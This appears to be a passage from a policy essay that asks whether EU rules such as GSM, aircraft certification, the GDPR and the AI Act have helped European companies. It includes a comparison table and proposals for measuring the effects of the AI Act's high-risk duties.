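European companies benefited from rules that solved a problem they could not solve alone. No manufacturer could have made Europe's phone networks compatible, and an airline would not take a manufacturer's word that a new aircraft was safe. Companies also had a practical way to comply. Meyers and de Streel stress that without one, a rule only adds costs. They also note that studies of Porter's idea often find that moderately strict rules work best, since very weak rules create paperwork without changing anything and very strict ones drive companies out.

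| Rule | Problem it addresses | Can companies comply? | Gain for European companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | Incompatible networks | Yes, manufacturers helped to design it | A large market and a lead of about 14 years in phones |
| Aircraft certification | Buyers and passengers cannot judge safety | Yes, through established tests | Access to most of the world, shared with Boeing |
| GDPR | Hidden use of personal data | Yes, but small companies find it harder | Little, even in privacy technology |
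| AI Act, frontier models | Severe risks that cross borders | Yes, for the large developers | Little, since few frontier developers are European |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | People cannot tell whether a system is faulty or biased | Only with difficulty until the standards are ready | Unknown |

The AI Act's safety rules address real problems of this kind, but they meet the other conditions less well. Late standards have left many companies without a clear way to comply, and buyers outside Europe have so far shown little interest in European approval.

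When the high-risk duties start in December 2027, researchers will have a chance to measure their effects better than anyone measured the GDPR's. Companies with fewer than 750 employees may use simpler paperwork, so researchers could compare firms just below that size with firms just above it. They could also compare the use of AI in hiring and lending in the EU and Britain. If the rules build trust, banks and employers in the EU should adopt these systems faster once the duties begin, and withdraw fewer of them. If the CE mark becomes an asset, foreign hospitals and governments should start to ask for it in their contracts, and insurers should charge less to cover certified systems.

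None of this will work unless someone records how many such systems are in use, and how often they fail, before the duties start. The app study, for example, used data from Google's store, and even its critics could not separate the law's effect from that of Google's purge without figures that only Google had.

The main purpose of a safety rule is to prevent harm, so commercial success is not the only test of its value. Meyers and de Streel caution against defending every rule as good for innovation when its real justification is something else. If the duties on high-risk systems spare many people an unfair refusal of a job or a loan, they may be worth keeping even if they never help a European company sell more products.
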